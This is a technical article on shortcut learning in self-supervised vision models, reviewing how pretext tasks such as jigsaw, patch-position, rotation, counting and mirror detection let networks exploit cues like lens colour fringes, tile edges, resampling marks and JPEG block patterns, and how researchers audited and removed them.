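# Shortcut learning in self-supervised vision models and how to audit it

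## Self-supervised training and what counts as a shortcut

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a neural network to predict the position of one patch of a photograph relative to another, a task they expected to require some knowledge of objects. On some photographs, the network instead used faint colour fringes left by the camera lens, which indicate where a patch is in the frame but not what it contains.

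Self-supervised learning means training a network on targets computed from the data itself, without human labels. Doersch and colleagues took the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, discarded the labels, and trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches cut from the same image. This is a *pretext task*, one that matters only for the features the network learns by solving it. The idea came from language processing, where models that predict the words around a given word learn useful numerical descriptions of words.

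After this training, researchers keep the encoder, the network that turns an image into a feature vector (a list of numbers describing the image). They can fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights further on labelled examples of a new task. Or they can freeze it, which means keeping its weights fixed, and train only a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen features as input. Transfer performance is how well the features work for the new task, such as classification or detection. A probe shows more clearly what the encoder learned from the pretext task, because fine-tuning can correct an encoder that learned the wrong thing.

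Success at the pretext task does not guarantee good transfer. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify which of four rotations they had applied to an image, then repeated the training with a small arrow in one corner of each image that revealed its orientation. A probe on the frozen features classified images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, with 81.8% accuracy after training on clean images but only 17.8% after training with the arrow, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

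### Four families of pretext task

In patch-position tasks, the network receives pieces of an image and predicts how they were arranged. Doersch and colleagues used pairs of patches in eight possible arrangements. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) shuffled nine tiles and trained the network to identify the permutation. In transformation tasks, the network receives an altered image and predicts the alteration, such as a rotation by 90 degrees. View matching trains the encoder to produce similar features for several randomly cropped and altered copies of one image. Contrastive learning also pushes apart the features of different images, called negative examples, whereas self-distillation trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network and needs no negative examples. The fourth family hides part of an image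 and trains the network to predict the hidden pixels or their features.

Wittscher (2026), in *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*, groups the first two families as "predictive" methods of declining importance, treats contrastive and generative methods (mostly masked prediction) as equally important today, and notes growing interest in hybrids. DINOv3 is a prominent hybrid, which Siméoni and colleagues (2025) present in *DINOv3* as a general-purpose encoder that performs well without fine-tuning. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies the same training method to electron microscopy, gives the loss as a weighted sum of four terms called DINO, iBOT, KoLeo and Gram. The DINO term matches views of an image and the iBOT term predicts masked patches, and the two have equal weight. The KoLeo term, with a weight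 of 0.1, spreads the features of different images apart. The optional Gram term keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint of the model. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for tissue slides trained with DINO, iBOT and Gram losses, explains the Gram term's purpose: long training keeps improving the description of the whole image, but the descriptions of individual patches lose their local structure. An auditor of such an encoder therefore has to consider both view matching and masked prediction, because a cue that is useless for one may solve the other.

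### Competing definitions of a shortcut

According to Doersch and colleagues, a pretext task should force the network to extract the information its designer wants, in their case high-level semantics. A "trivial" shortcut lets the network do the task without that information, so what counts as a shortcut depends on the designer's intention. Examples include color fringes from the lens and textures that continue from one patch into the next.

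Noroozi and Favaro moved the yardstick to the later task. Their shortcuts are solutions that suit the pretext task but not the target tasks, for which they name object classification, detection and segmentation. Their first example is a jigsaw network that sees only one shuffled version of each image. Such a network could tie the appearance of each tile to a fixed place in the puzzle. If $F_i$ stands for the features of tile $i$ and $L_i$ for its location, the probability of the whole arrangement then splits into nine separate guesses:

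$$p(L_1,\dots,L_9 \mid F_1,\dots,F_9) = \prod_{i=1}^{9} p(L_i \mid F_i)$$

Each $F_i$ would carry an arbitrary position on a grid and nothing about which part of which object the tile shows.

This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose encoder because whoever trains it usually does not know the target task. Minderer and colleagues therefore defined shortcuts by the pretext task alone, as easily learned features that predict the pretext label and let the network stop learning once it has found them. Some of these features may be useful later, so the researchers did not try to remove shortcuts permanently. They trained on images both with the easy cues and with those cues disguised by a second network, then combined the two sets of features.

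The definition of a shortcut most often quoted in machine learning comes from supervised training, where people supply the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts decision rules by how far they generalise. Some rules work only on the training data. Others also work on new data from the same source (an i.i.d. test), but only some of these keep working when the data change systematically (an out-of-distribution test). A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test, which the intended solution would pass. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network trained on these images easily classifies new ones of the same kind, but drops to random guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because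 it learned location instead of shape.

This definition does not carry over neatly to pretext tasks. A network that predicts rotation from watermarks would fit it, passing an i.i.d. test and failing on unmarked photographs, but nobody needs its rotation predictions. The harm appears when the network's features are transferred to another task. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) also observes that transfer often exposes shortcut solutions. However, transfer is a less precise test than a controlled one, because features can transfer badly simply because the new images differ from the old ones, with no shortcut involved.

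A watermark can count as a shortcut under one definition and not under another. Suppose every photograph in a collection has the same logo printed upright in a corner, and the pretext task is to predict rotation. Minderer and colleagues observed that logos and watermarks let a network predict orientation from simple text features. This is a shortcut under their definition, whatever the network is used for later, and under the 2015 definition, because the designer wanted the network to learn about objects. Under Noroozi and Favaro's definition, the logo features are a shortcut if the next task is object classification, but not if it is finding watermarked images, which requires those features. Under the test that Geirhos and colleagues propose, the answer depends on which images come later. If every new photograph carries the logo, the rule of reading orientation from it never fails, so no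 test exposes it.

Definitions can also disagree about whether a useful feature is a shortcut. Minderer and colleagues found that dogs' eyes provided an easy solution to a pretext task, so they count eyes as a shortcut. But someone building an animal classifier would want to keep those features, and few designers would call them trivial.

The most workable definition of a shortcut for auditing is an easily learned solution to the training task that lets the network succeed without learning the features the task was meant to teach. The cue it relies on can still be informative. A *nuisance cue* is a property of the image, such as the logo, that helps solve the pretext task but carries little information about the scene or its objects. The dog's eyes are not a nuisance cue, but a network that learned nothing else about dogs would still have taken a shortcut.

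### Why networks learn easy features first

These definitions matter partly because networks do not learn all the useful features in their training data. One reason is the loss function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. When an easy cue already gives the right answer, little error remains to drive the learning of harder features.

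Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a network learns when more than one predicts the label. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of shapes in various textures and colours, with labels that two of these features predicted perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how easily a linear classifier could read the features from the networks before training. In some cases the less favoured feature became harder to recover than it had been from the untrained network, an effect known as feature suppression.

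Their second experiment tested whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the string held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or computation. The network relied on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed 90% of the time. The network had five layers and 256 training examples, so the exact point at which it switched features means little for a large vision model, but the result shows that a network can rely on the weaker predictor.

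Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two quantities names. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label; *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built each input as a sum of a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets how much louder the shortcut is. When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier leans on both to some degree. They therefore measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. With equal predictivity the networks favoured the louder feature, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. Depth increased the bias. So did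 nonlinear units, while linear models were relatively unbiased, a difference the group also derived mathematically for very wide two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions.

The size of a feature in an image affects how much a model relies on it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 tended to rely on the feature with the larger pixel area, even when it was less predictive. This may be why models so often rely on the background, which fills much of a photograph, rather than the object in front of it.

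More data helps only under certain conditions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as a compressor that picks the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes compared with the true distribution. With little data the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. Equating the costs of a shortcut rule $s$ and a more complex intended rule $r$ gives the amount of data at which the learner should switch:

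$$N^{*} = \frac{L(r) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(r)}$$

The denominator is how much better the intended rule predicts the pretext label than the shortcut does. If a cue predicts the label as well as the objects do, as a logo on every photograph would, the denominator is zero and no number of photographs will cause the switch. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' warning that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset merely grows. If only a tenth of the photographs carry the logo, adding more photographs should help.

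Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits and report that networks switched from one feature to another in the order it predicts. A watermark is easy to learn when it is always the same, but watermarks were the *hard* feature in this benchmark because they came from banks of random patterns that a network had to memorise.

It is unclear how general the preference for simple features is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with each half predicting the label perfectly. Every network they trained ignored the photograph, and scale, regularisation and ensembling did not change that. The same paper describes a way to find networks that do use the photograph, so ignoring it is a strong tendency but not inevitable.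 *Representation biases* (2025) finds that the order of learning explains only part of the advantage of easy features, since training on the hard feature first narrows the gap but does not close it. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in natural data are the simple ones.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised training. It applies best to patch-position and rotation tasks, which replace human labels with computed ones and often use the same loss as supervised training. View matching and masked prediction use different losses, so they need separate evidence.

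### Present, decodable, used

The statement that an encoder "picks up watermarks" can mean three things. The first is that watermarks are present in the training images and predict the pretext target, which can be checked without an encoder. The second is that watermarks are decodable, so that a probe trained on the frozen features can tell marked images from unmarked ones. The third is that some decision depends on them, so that changing only the watermark changes the output.

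Neither of the first two claims establishes the third. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50, which had no task to use colour for. When they trained a network on one feature, the irrelevant features became harder to decode but stayed above chance. A probe that finds watermarks in an encoder therefore needs to be compared, at least, with the same probe on an untrained encoder of the same design. A feature can also be present in the data without being decodable from the network. In the experiment with bit strings, the hard feature was present and predicted the label well, but decoders recovered it reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. Those tests, which address the third claim, made one feature uninformative in the test data and measured how well the network did with the other.

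Comparing whole feature spaces cannot replace such a test. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard feature, and its representation closely resembled that of a network trained to report only the easy one. An auditor who relied on similarity could have missed the hard feature.

With a self-supervised encoder, either the pretext prediction during training or the later classifier's output may depend on a cue, so one also has to say which of these decisions, at least, uses it. A logo may determine every rotation prediction but get no weight from a probe that classifies dog breeds. The reverse can also happen. Geirhos and colleagues describe a supervised network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. A self-supervised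 encoder might keep that token in its features even if no pretext task had depended on it, and a probe trained on scans from the same hospitals could then use it as a shortcut.

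## Lens, colour and edge cues in patch-position tasks

Patch-position tasks are now mostly of historical interest, as the tasks where researchers first identified shortcuts in self-supervised vision. Few large models train on them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* that jigsaw tasks never became mainstream for learning visual features because they generally performed worse than the dominant methods, and that they gain less from larger models and datasets. In *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the early tasks a poor fit for large-scale training of vision transformers, the architecture most current encoders use. They reintroduce relative position as an extra loss on top of an existing method, but tested it only on small and base-sized models. The loss raised probe accuracy on ImageNet from 61.1%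 to 66.1% for MoCo v3, a contrastive method, but only from 72.8% to 73.0% for DINO, which uses self-distillation.

### Eight positions and nine tiles

In Doersch and colleagues' task, the network receives two patches of 96 by 96 pixels, the second from one of the eight positions around the first. Each patch passes through its own copy of an AlexNet-style network, and the copies share weights. Only the last two layers with weights receive input from both patches, so the network has to do most of the recognition on each patch separately. It outputs a probability for each of the eight positions.

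The trained network chose the right position 38.4% of the time on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, a standard object-detection dataset, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People do about as well as the network. Accuracy was about the same, 39.2%, when both patches came from within a labelled object, although the researchers had expected the task to be easier there because an object's parts have a typical layout. For cars, it reached 45.6%. They concluded that the network was almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of the scene as to objects.

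For their jigsaw task, Noroozi and Favaro cropped a 225-by-225-pixel square from a photograph, divided it into a three-by-three grid and took a 64-by-64-pixel tile from each cell. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so the researchers fixed a list of at most 1,000 in advance, and the network outputs a probability for each one.

Noroozi and Favaro's *context-free network* processes nine colour tiles separately, using nine copies of the same layers, and combines information from different tiles only in the final fully connected layers. They rejected the more obvious design, which stacks the tiles into one input with 27 channels, because its first layer could compare textures across tiles directly. A network that could do this learned low-level correlations instead of object parts. Despite keeping the tiles separate, the context-free network was nearly as accurate as AlexNet when trained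 with labels on ImageNet (57.1% compared with 57.4%).

### Edges, brightness and fixed slots

Late fusion makes it harder to compare patches pixel by pixel, but each copy can still encode what lies at the border of its patch. A horizon that leaves one patch at a certain height and enters the next at the same height indicates how the two fit together, whatever else they show. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels between patches, half a patch width. Because a long straight line can span a gap, they also moved each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction. Noroozi and Favaro placed each tile at random within its cell, which leaves a gap of 11 pixels on average and anything from 0 to 22 in a given case. (Another passage of their paper gives larger cells and a gap of 21 pixels.)

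It is unclear how much the random shift helps. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a convolutional network can match simple patterns at any offset, so moving the patches by a few pixels may not prevent the matching. The shift also hides the true distance between patches, which is useful information. If an animal's head is in one patch and its feet in another, the network cannot tell whether they are 30 pixels apart or 60. When they instead moved all the patches of a set together, which kept the spacing fixed, accuracy after transfer rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points across two datasets, one of bird species and one of car models. It rose by 1.1 points when some of the patches also came from differently scaled copies of the image, which makes lines harder to match. They add that some matching of lines may help a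 network form its first, simple features. These findings are not evidence against leaving a gap between patches, since removing the gap clearly hurt results in the jigsaw task.

Recent jigsaw tasks often keep edge cues. Wu and colleagues train a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, to order nine tiles that meet edge to edge. In the video version of the task, they cut 5% of the frames from both ends of every clip so that the model could not match the last frame of one clip to the first frame of another. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) uses a training prompt that includes an instruction to check whether colours, textures and lines continue from one tile into the next. Edge matching may not be a shortcut here, if a shortcut is whatever defeats the designer's intention, since these models can already recognise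 objects and their designers want closer attention to visual detail.

These cues are more of a problem when a jigsaw is used as a test. Shen and colleagues report that adding their loss to MAE, a masked-prediction method, raised its accuracy on a nine-tile puzzle from 78% to 99%, which they interpret as better spatial understanding. If the tiles touch, some of that accuracy could come from matching their borders.

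Brightness is a less visible cue. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to have a similar average brightness and a similar spread of pixel values. Doersch and colleagues regarded this as a safeguard, because two patches from the same photograph share its lighting and colours, which therefore reveal little about direction. With nine tiles, the similarity becomes informative because the most similar tiles are probably neighbours, and a network can work out much of the arrangement from that. Noroozi and Favaro therefore normalised each tile separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

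To keep the network from tying each tile to a fixed slot, Noroozi and Favaro showed it an average of 69 shuffled versions of every image. They also chose orders with as large a Hamming distance as possible, which is the number of slots in which two orders differ. Each tile then turns up in many slots, so its appearance no longer predicts its slot.

### Colour fringes from the lens

Chromatic aberration survived the gap and the random shift. A lens bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, and in some cameras this leaves the green channel slightly shrunken toward the centre of the image relative to red and blue. If $p$ is the position of an edge in the red and blue channels and $c$ is the optical centre, the displacement of the same edge in the green channel is roughly

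$$\delta = -k\,(p - c),$$

where $k$ is a small constant that depends on the lens. With $k = 0.001$, an edge 1,000 pixels from the centre has a green copy one pixel further in, which produces a green fringe on one side and a magenta fringe on the other. The direction of the displacement points to the centre, and its size grows with the distance. A network that locates both patches on the lens in this way can subtract one position from the other without recognising anything in either.

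Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked up the nearest neighbours of individual patches in the network's feature space. Some patches matched others from the same place in the frame, regardless of content. They then trained a network to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from that patch alone. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on the best 10% of images its root-mean-square error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the centre of the image.

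That comparison somewhat favours the network, because choosing the images on which a predictor did best lowers its error even if it has learned little. It is more informative to compare .255 with .321, the error after the researchers removed the colour cue, again on the best 10% of images. Removing the cue eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre.

They removed the cue with a projection. Let $a = [-1, 2, -1]$ be the direction in red-green-blue space that runs from magenta to green. Multiplying each pixel by

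$$B = I - \frac{a^{T}a}{aa^{T}} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

subtracts whatever part of its colour lies along that direction. Take the greenish pixel (100, 140, 100). Its product with $a$ is $-100 + 280 - 100 = 80$, and $aa^{T}$ is 6, so the projection subtracts $80/6 \approx 13.3$ times $a$, or about $(-13.3, 26.7, -13.3)$. What remains is about 113 in each channel, a neutral grey. A magenta pixel of (140, 100, 140) also turns grey, but at about 127.

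The projection removes the colour of the two fringes but keeps their difference in brightness, because the entries of $a$ sum to zero and the sum of the three channels therefore stays the same. This brightness difference may be one reason why the error stayed below .371. Other position cues, such as darker corners or sky at the top, would also remain after the projection.

Doersch and colleagues' alternative was colour dropping, which replaces two randomly chosen channels of each patch's three with faint noise, so that there is no displacement between channels to detect. Noroozi and Favaro kept only the central square of each photograph, where the fringes are weaker. They also made 30% of the training images greyscale and shifted the colour channels of the remaining images against each other by up to 2 pixels. They called this shifting colour jittering, a term that elsewhere usually means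 random changes of hue or brightness.

Doersch and colleagues' network scored 45.7 on object detection in Pascal VOC 2007 after pre-training with the projection, and 46.3 after pre-training with colour dropping. The same network scored 39.8 without pre-training. The score is mean average precision, which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. Their experiments show that a network can learn chromatic aberration, but not how much this harms the features, because the paper reports no score for a network pre-trained on untreated colour.

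### What each jigsaw cue cost

To measure the harm from shortcuts, Noroozi and Favaro trained the jigsaw network with all the remedies, then with one left out at a time. They fine-tuned each network for detection on Pascal VOC 2007.

| Training condition | Jigsaw accuracy (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All remedies | 88 | 52.6 |
| No gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| No normalisation of each tile | 90 | 43.5 |
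| No colour jitter | 89 | 51.1 |

Each time a remedy was left out, the network became better at the jigsaw and worse at detection. Leaving out a remedy gives the network one more source of information about the same puzzles. If jigsaw accuracy rises, the network has probably used that information. If detection also gets worse, using it has left the network with poorer features for recognising objects. Neither result is enough alone, because jigsaw accuracy might rise through information that is useful for other tasks, and detection can get worse for other reasons.

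The rise in jigsaw accuracy is a poor guide to the loss in detection. Without the gap, accuracy rose by 10 points and detection fell by 4.9. Without normalisation, accuracy rose by only 2 points but detection fell by 9.1. A plausible explanation is that accuracy measures how many puzzles the network solves, whereas the features depend on how it solves them. If a brightness cue mostly solves puzzles the network could have solved from object parts, accuracy hardly changes, but the network no longer needs to learn the parts. Edges may settle many puzzles that object parts leave ambiguous, such as which of two tiles of grass goes on the left, so they raise accuracy without displacing as much learning about parts.

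A score as low as 43.5 suggests that pre-training had become almost useless. Doersch and colleagues report 45.6 on the same benchmark for a network with no pretext training, whose initial weights came from clustering image data. Their network differed somewhat from Noroozi and Favaro's, so the comparison is only approximate.

The loss of 1.5 points without colour jitter is harder to interpret. It is probably not noise, because five versions of the jigsaw with between 35 and 100 permutations gave detection scores within 0.4 points of each other. But colour jitter was only one of three measures against chromatic aberration, and if the central crop and the greyscale images stayed in place, the cue's full effect could be larger. The gap and normalisation figures may include gains unrelated to shortcuts, because taking tiles from random places and rescaling them also adds variety to the training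 data, which can improve features even where no shortcut exists.

Higher pretext accuracy with worse transfer is evidence of a shortcut only if the task stays the same. When Noroozi and Favaro cut the number of permutations from 100 to 10, jigsaw accuracy rose from 88% to 97% and detection fell from 52.6 to 49.2. The images contained no new cue, but the task had become easier. With only six permutations that differ in every slot, identifying the origin of one tile is enough to solve the whole puzzle. Accuracy and transfer can also rise together. With 1,000 permutations, increasing the average Hamming distance from about 4 to 8 made the orders easier to tell apart and raised both jigsaw accuracy, from 54% to 71%, and detection, from 50.2 to 53.2. Noroozi and Favaro concluded that a good task "is neither simple nor ambiguous".

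### When the remedy costs more than the cue

All the treatments for chromatic aberration remove or distort some colour information, which can matter for the later task. Mundhenk and colleagues therefore included a bird species dataset in their tests, because colour patterns are among the main ways to tell birds apart. They also proposed a gentler treatment, chroma blurring. It converts the image to the Lab colour space, which has one channel for lightness and two for colour. It then replaces each value in the colour channels with the average over a 13 by 13 pixel window and leaves the lightness channel unchanged. This mostly removes colour fringes one or two pixels wide and usually preserves larger areas of colour, such as a red breast or a yellow wing bar, although strongly saturated colours can bleed into their surroundings.

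The researchers compared three versions of the same training, averaging three runs for each. Without colour treatment, the network classified 65.0% of the birds and 80.2% of the cars correctly after fine-tuning. Colour dropping reduced this to 62.4% and 79.7%, while chroma blurring raised it to 65.2% and 81.0%. Colour dropping therefore did more harm on both datasets than the aberration it was meant to remove. The loss on birds is easy to explain, but they found the loss on cars puzzling.

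This also changes how to read their main results, where the gain attributed to chroma blurring is about 1.5 points, averaged over birds and cars. The baseline for that figure dropped colour, as the original two-patch method did. The gain over untreated colour was 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from no longer dropping colour.

The gain from chroma blurring shrank to 0.04 points when Mundhenk and colleagues combined it with their other techniques. They think one of these, turning some images upside down and giving the upside-down arrangements their own classes, had already weakened the aberration cue. A colour fringe that indicates the upper left corner of an upright photograph indicates the lower right of an inverted one, so a network that relies on fringes alone is wrong half the time, or three quarters of the time with four rotations.

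Without chroma blurring, however, the first layer still contained filters sensitive to aberration. The transfer scores may also understate aberration's influence, since they come from fine-tuned networks. They do suggest that aberration is a small problem for fine-tuned networks compared with edges and brightness.

### Traces that reveal a crop

Photographs contain other traces of position besides lens defects. In *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020), Van Hoorick and Vondrick investigated which ones a network can use. They collected about 700,000 photographs from Flickr and kept them at up to 2,048 pixels on the longer side, because shrinking an image destroys fine lens defects. The network had to assign a single patch to one of 16 cells in a four-by-four grid. Its accuracy was about 21%, compared with 6% for guessing. It did best on patches with many edges and visible fringes, and its predictions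 were least certain for blurred or smooth patches, including those from high-end cameras.

To test whether the fringes affected accuracy or just accompanied detailed images, the researchers exaggerated them by shrinking the green channel of 3,500 test photographs further toward the centre. The network's accuracy improved considerably. It also improved when they strengthened vignetting, the gradual darkening of a photograph toward its corners. A patch from the left side is slightly brighter on its right, so the change in brightness indicates the direction of the centre even without colour.

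When they converted the test photographs to greyscale, accuracy fell to 15%, still well above chance, so about 40% of the network's advantage over guessing depended on colour. This may be an overestimate, because the network had trained only on colour images. The researchers attribute the rest of the advantage to vignetting and to regularities in what people photograph and how they frame it. Converting images to greyscale, a common remedy for chromatic aberration, therefore leaves much of the positional information in place.

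They next trained a network to detect cropped photographs. The crops kept between 50% and 90% of each side's length. A version that saw only 16 small, high-resolution patches was right 77% of the time, and one that saw only a thumbnail of the whole image was right 79% of the time. A version that saw both was right 86% of the time. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photographs were right 67% of the time.

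A thumbnail is too small to show fringes, but it does show composition. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and hold the camera level, so half a face at the edge of the frame suggests a crop. On photographs that Van Hoorick and Vondrick took with the camera tilted, the thumbnail version's accuracy fell to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the patch version still reached 70%. On close-ups of textures, the thumbnail version scored 54% and the patch version 67%. On photographs of smooth surfaces such as white walls, which have neither edges nor composition, the patch version scored only 55%. Each set contained between 15 and 127 photographs, so small differences between them mean little. Converting the images to greyscale lowered the patch version's accuracy by 5 points and the thumbnail version's by 1, as one would expect if fringes matter mainly in the patches.

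Cropping can also leave traces unrelated to lenses or photographers. A cropped image has fewer pixels, so shrinking it to thumbnail size leaves different resampling artefacts, which a network can detect. Van Hoorick and Vondrick resized every image three times to random dimensions, with a randomly chosen interpolation method, before making the thumbnail. To check the result, they replaced each crop with the whole image rescaled to the same size. The thumbnail version's accuracy fell to 50%, which means it had been using the content of the cropped images, not their resolution.

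One leak came from the make-up of the training batches rather than from the images. While training the patch network, the researchers found that training accuracy was unnaturally high whenever all 64 patches in a batch came from the same grid cell, but validation accuracy did not rise. The effect disappeared when they used a batch size of one or mixed all 16 positions in every batch. They suspect batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch and so lets information pass between examples, but they did not investigate further.

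Contrastive methods also usually create their views by random cropping. Van Hoorick and Vondrick expect contrastive encoders to pick up some of the same lens and composition traces, but they did not test any.

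## Recording and editing traces in rotation, reflection and video tasks

In transformation tasks, a network has to identify how researchers altered an image or video clip. The answer can leak if the software that makes the alteration leaves a mark, or if the alteration reverses a mark that the camera or compression software had already left.

### Rotation and right angles

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained networks to identify whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They reasoned that to recognise that a dog is upside down, a network has to find the dog, recognise its parts and learn how dogs usually appear in photographs.

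"Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations" uses right angles partly to avoid editing marks. A 90-degree rotation only moves pixels to new places, and can be done by flipping the image and swapping its rows and columns. After a 45-degree rotation, the old and new pixel grids don't line up, so the software has to interpolate, or compute each new pixel from several old ones. This slightly changes the fine texture, which a network could detect. Changing an image's scale or proportions has the same drawback.

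The evidence that interpolation does harm here is weak. A classifier trained on the network's features reached 89.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network was trained with four rotations, and 88.51% when it was trained with eight, in steps of 45 degrees. The researchers had already cropped away the empty corners that a diagonal rotation produces. They suggest that the lower accuracy may come from interpolation marks, or from eight orientations being too hard to tell apart. Interpolating all eight versions equally would separate the two explanations.

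With four rotations, the object classifier's accuracy rose along with rotation prediction accuracy, the opposite of what a dominant shortcut would produce. However, the classifier reached only 61.73% on features from the last of the network's four blocks, compared with 89.06% on features from the second. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later layers had specialised in rotation. A poor probe result on the last layer alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

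### Counting and the marks of downsampling

Resampling marks did much more damage in a task from Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017), in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*. They wanted a network to count visual elements, such as eyes or wheels, without labels. If they cut a photograph into four tiles, the counts for the tiles should add up to the count for the whole. The network $\phi$ therefore had to satisfy

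$$\phi(D \circ x) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \phi(T_j \circ x),$$

where $D$ halves the width and height of the photograph $x$, and $T_j$ cuts out tile $j$. The shrunken photograph and the tiles are all the same size. The loss also required the sum for one photograph to differ from the features of another, so that the network could not output zero for everything.

A colour histogram almost solves this task. Suppose a photograph contains 4,000 red pixels. The four tiles together also contain 4,000, but the shrunken version contains only about 1,000. The histogram works if the network can recognise a tile and divide its counts by four:

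$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{hist}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a tile} \\ \text{hist}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is downsampled.} \end{cases}$$

Different photographs usually have different histograms, so this solution also satisfies the second part of the loss. Resampling marks make this solution possible because only the shrunken photograph has them.

To find out whether networks used these marks, Noroozi and colleagues trained with one downsampling method and tested with another, keeping the photographs the same. A network trained with Lanczos downsampling had an error of 0.19 when tested with Lanczos and 1.02 when tested with bilinear downsampling. When they picked the method at random at every training step, the error stayed between 0.29 and 0.37 for all the test methods.

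Mixing the methods also improved transfer. The detection score on Pascal VOC 2007 was between 47.3 and 49.2 with a single method and 51.4 with the mixture. The Lanczos network had the lowest error on its own training method and the lowest detection score, a combination that also indicated shortcuts in the jigsaw experiments. Part of the gain from mixing may come from more varied training images.

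Chromatic aberration can also reveal a tile, because the colour fringes point toward the middle in the shrunken photograph but toward one corner in a tile. The detection score was 48.2 after training only on colour images, 50.4 only on greyscale images, and 51.4 on a mixture with one third colour. Greyscale training therefore worked better than colour training, unlike in the patch-position experiments on birds and cars. But greyscale also removes colour from the histogram, so the gain can't be attributed to removing chromatic aberration alone.

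### How a camera marks left and right

In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish photographs from their mirror images. They wanted to know which things, such as writing, look different when mirrored. But networks that started from random weights picked up faint signals unrelated to what the photographs showed. The researchers showed that two standard steps in digital photography can produce such signals.

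The first step is demosaicing. Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a grid of filters that repeats every two pixels. In a typical layout, one row alternates green and red and the next alternates blue and green. The camera estimates the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, which leaves a faint regular pattern. The second step is JPEG compression, which divides the image, starting at the left edge, into blocks 8 pixels wide for brightness and usually 16 for colour.

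The two patterns together distinguish left from right. If the columns of pixels are numbered from 0, the even columns have green and blue filters, and the odd columns have red and green ones. Each colour block is 16 columns wide, and the first starts at column 0, so every block begins with a green-and-blue column and ends with a red-and-green one. In the mirrored photograph, every block begins with a red-and-green column. A network that detects both patterns can identify the reflection even if the picture is pure noise.

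A network given random crops cannot detect mirroring from the filter pattern or the blocks alone. The mirrored filter pattern looks like the original shifted sideways by one pixel, and random cropping can produce that shift too. The same is true of the blocks. But cropping moves both patterns together, so it does not change how they line up.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of random noise, which have no left or right. On random crops, the networks' accuracy was no better than 50% after demosaicing or JPEG compression alone, but reached 100% after both. Without cropping, the image's width also matters. The filter pattern is symmetrical only if the width is odd, and the block pattern is symmetrical only if the width is a multiple of 16, because incomplete blocks always fall at the right and bottom edges. No width meets both conditions. The networks' results at widths of 99, 100 and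 112 pixels matched these predictions.

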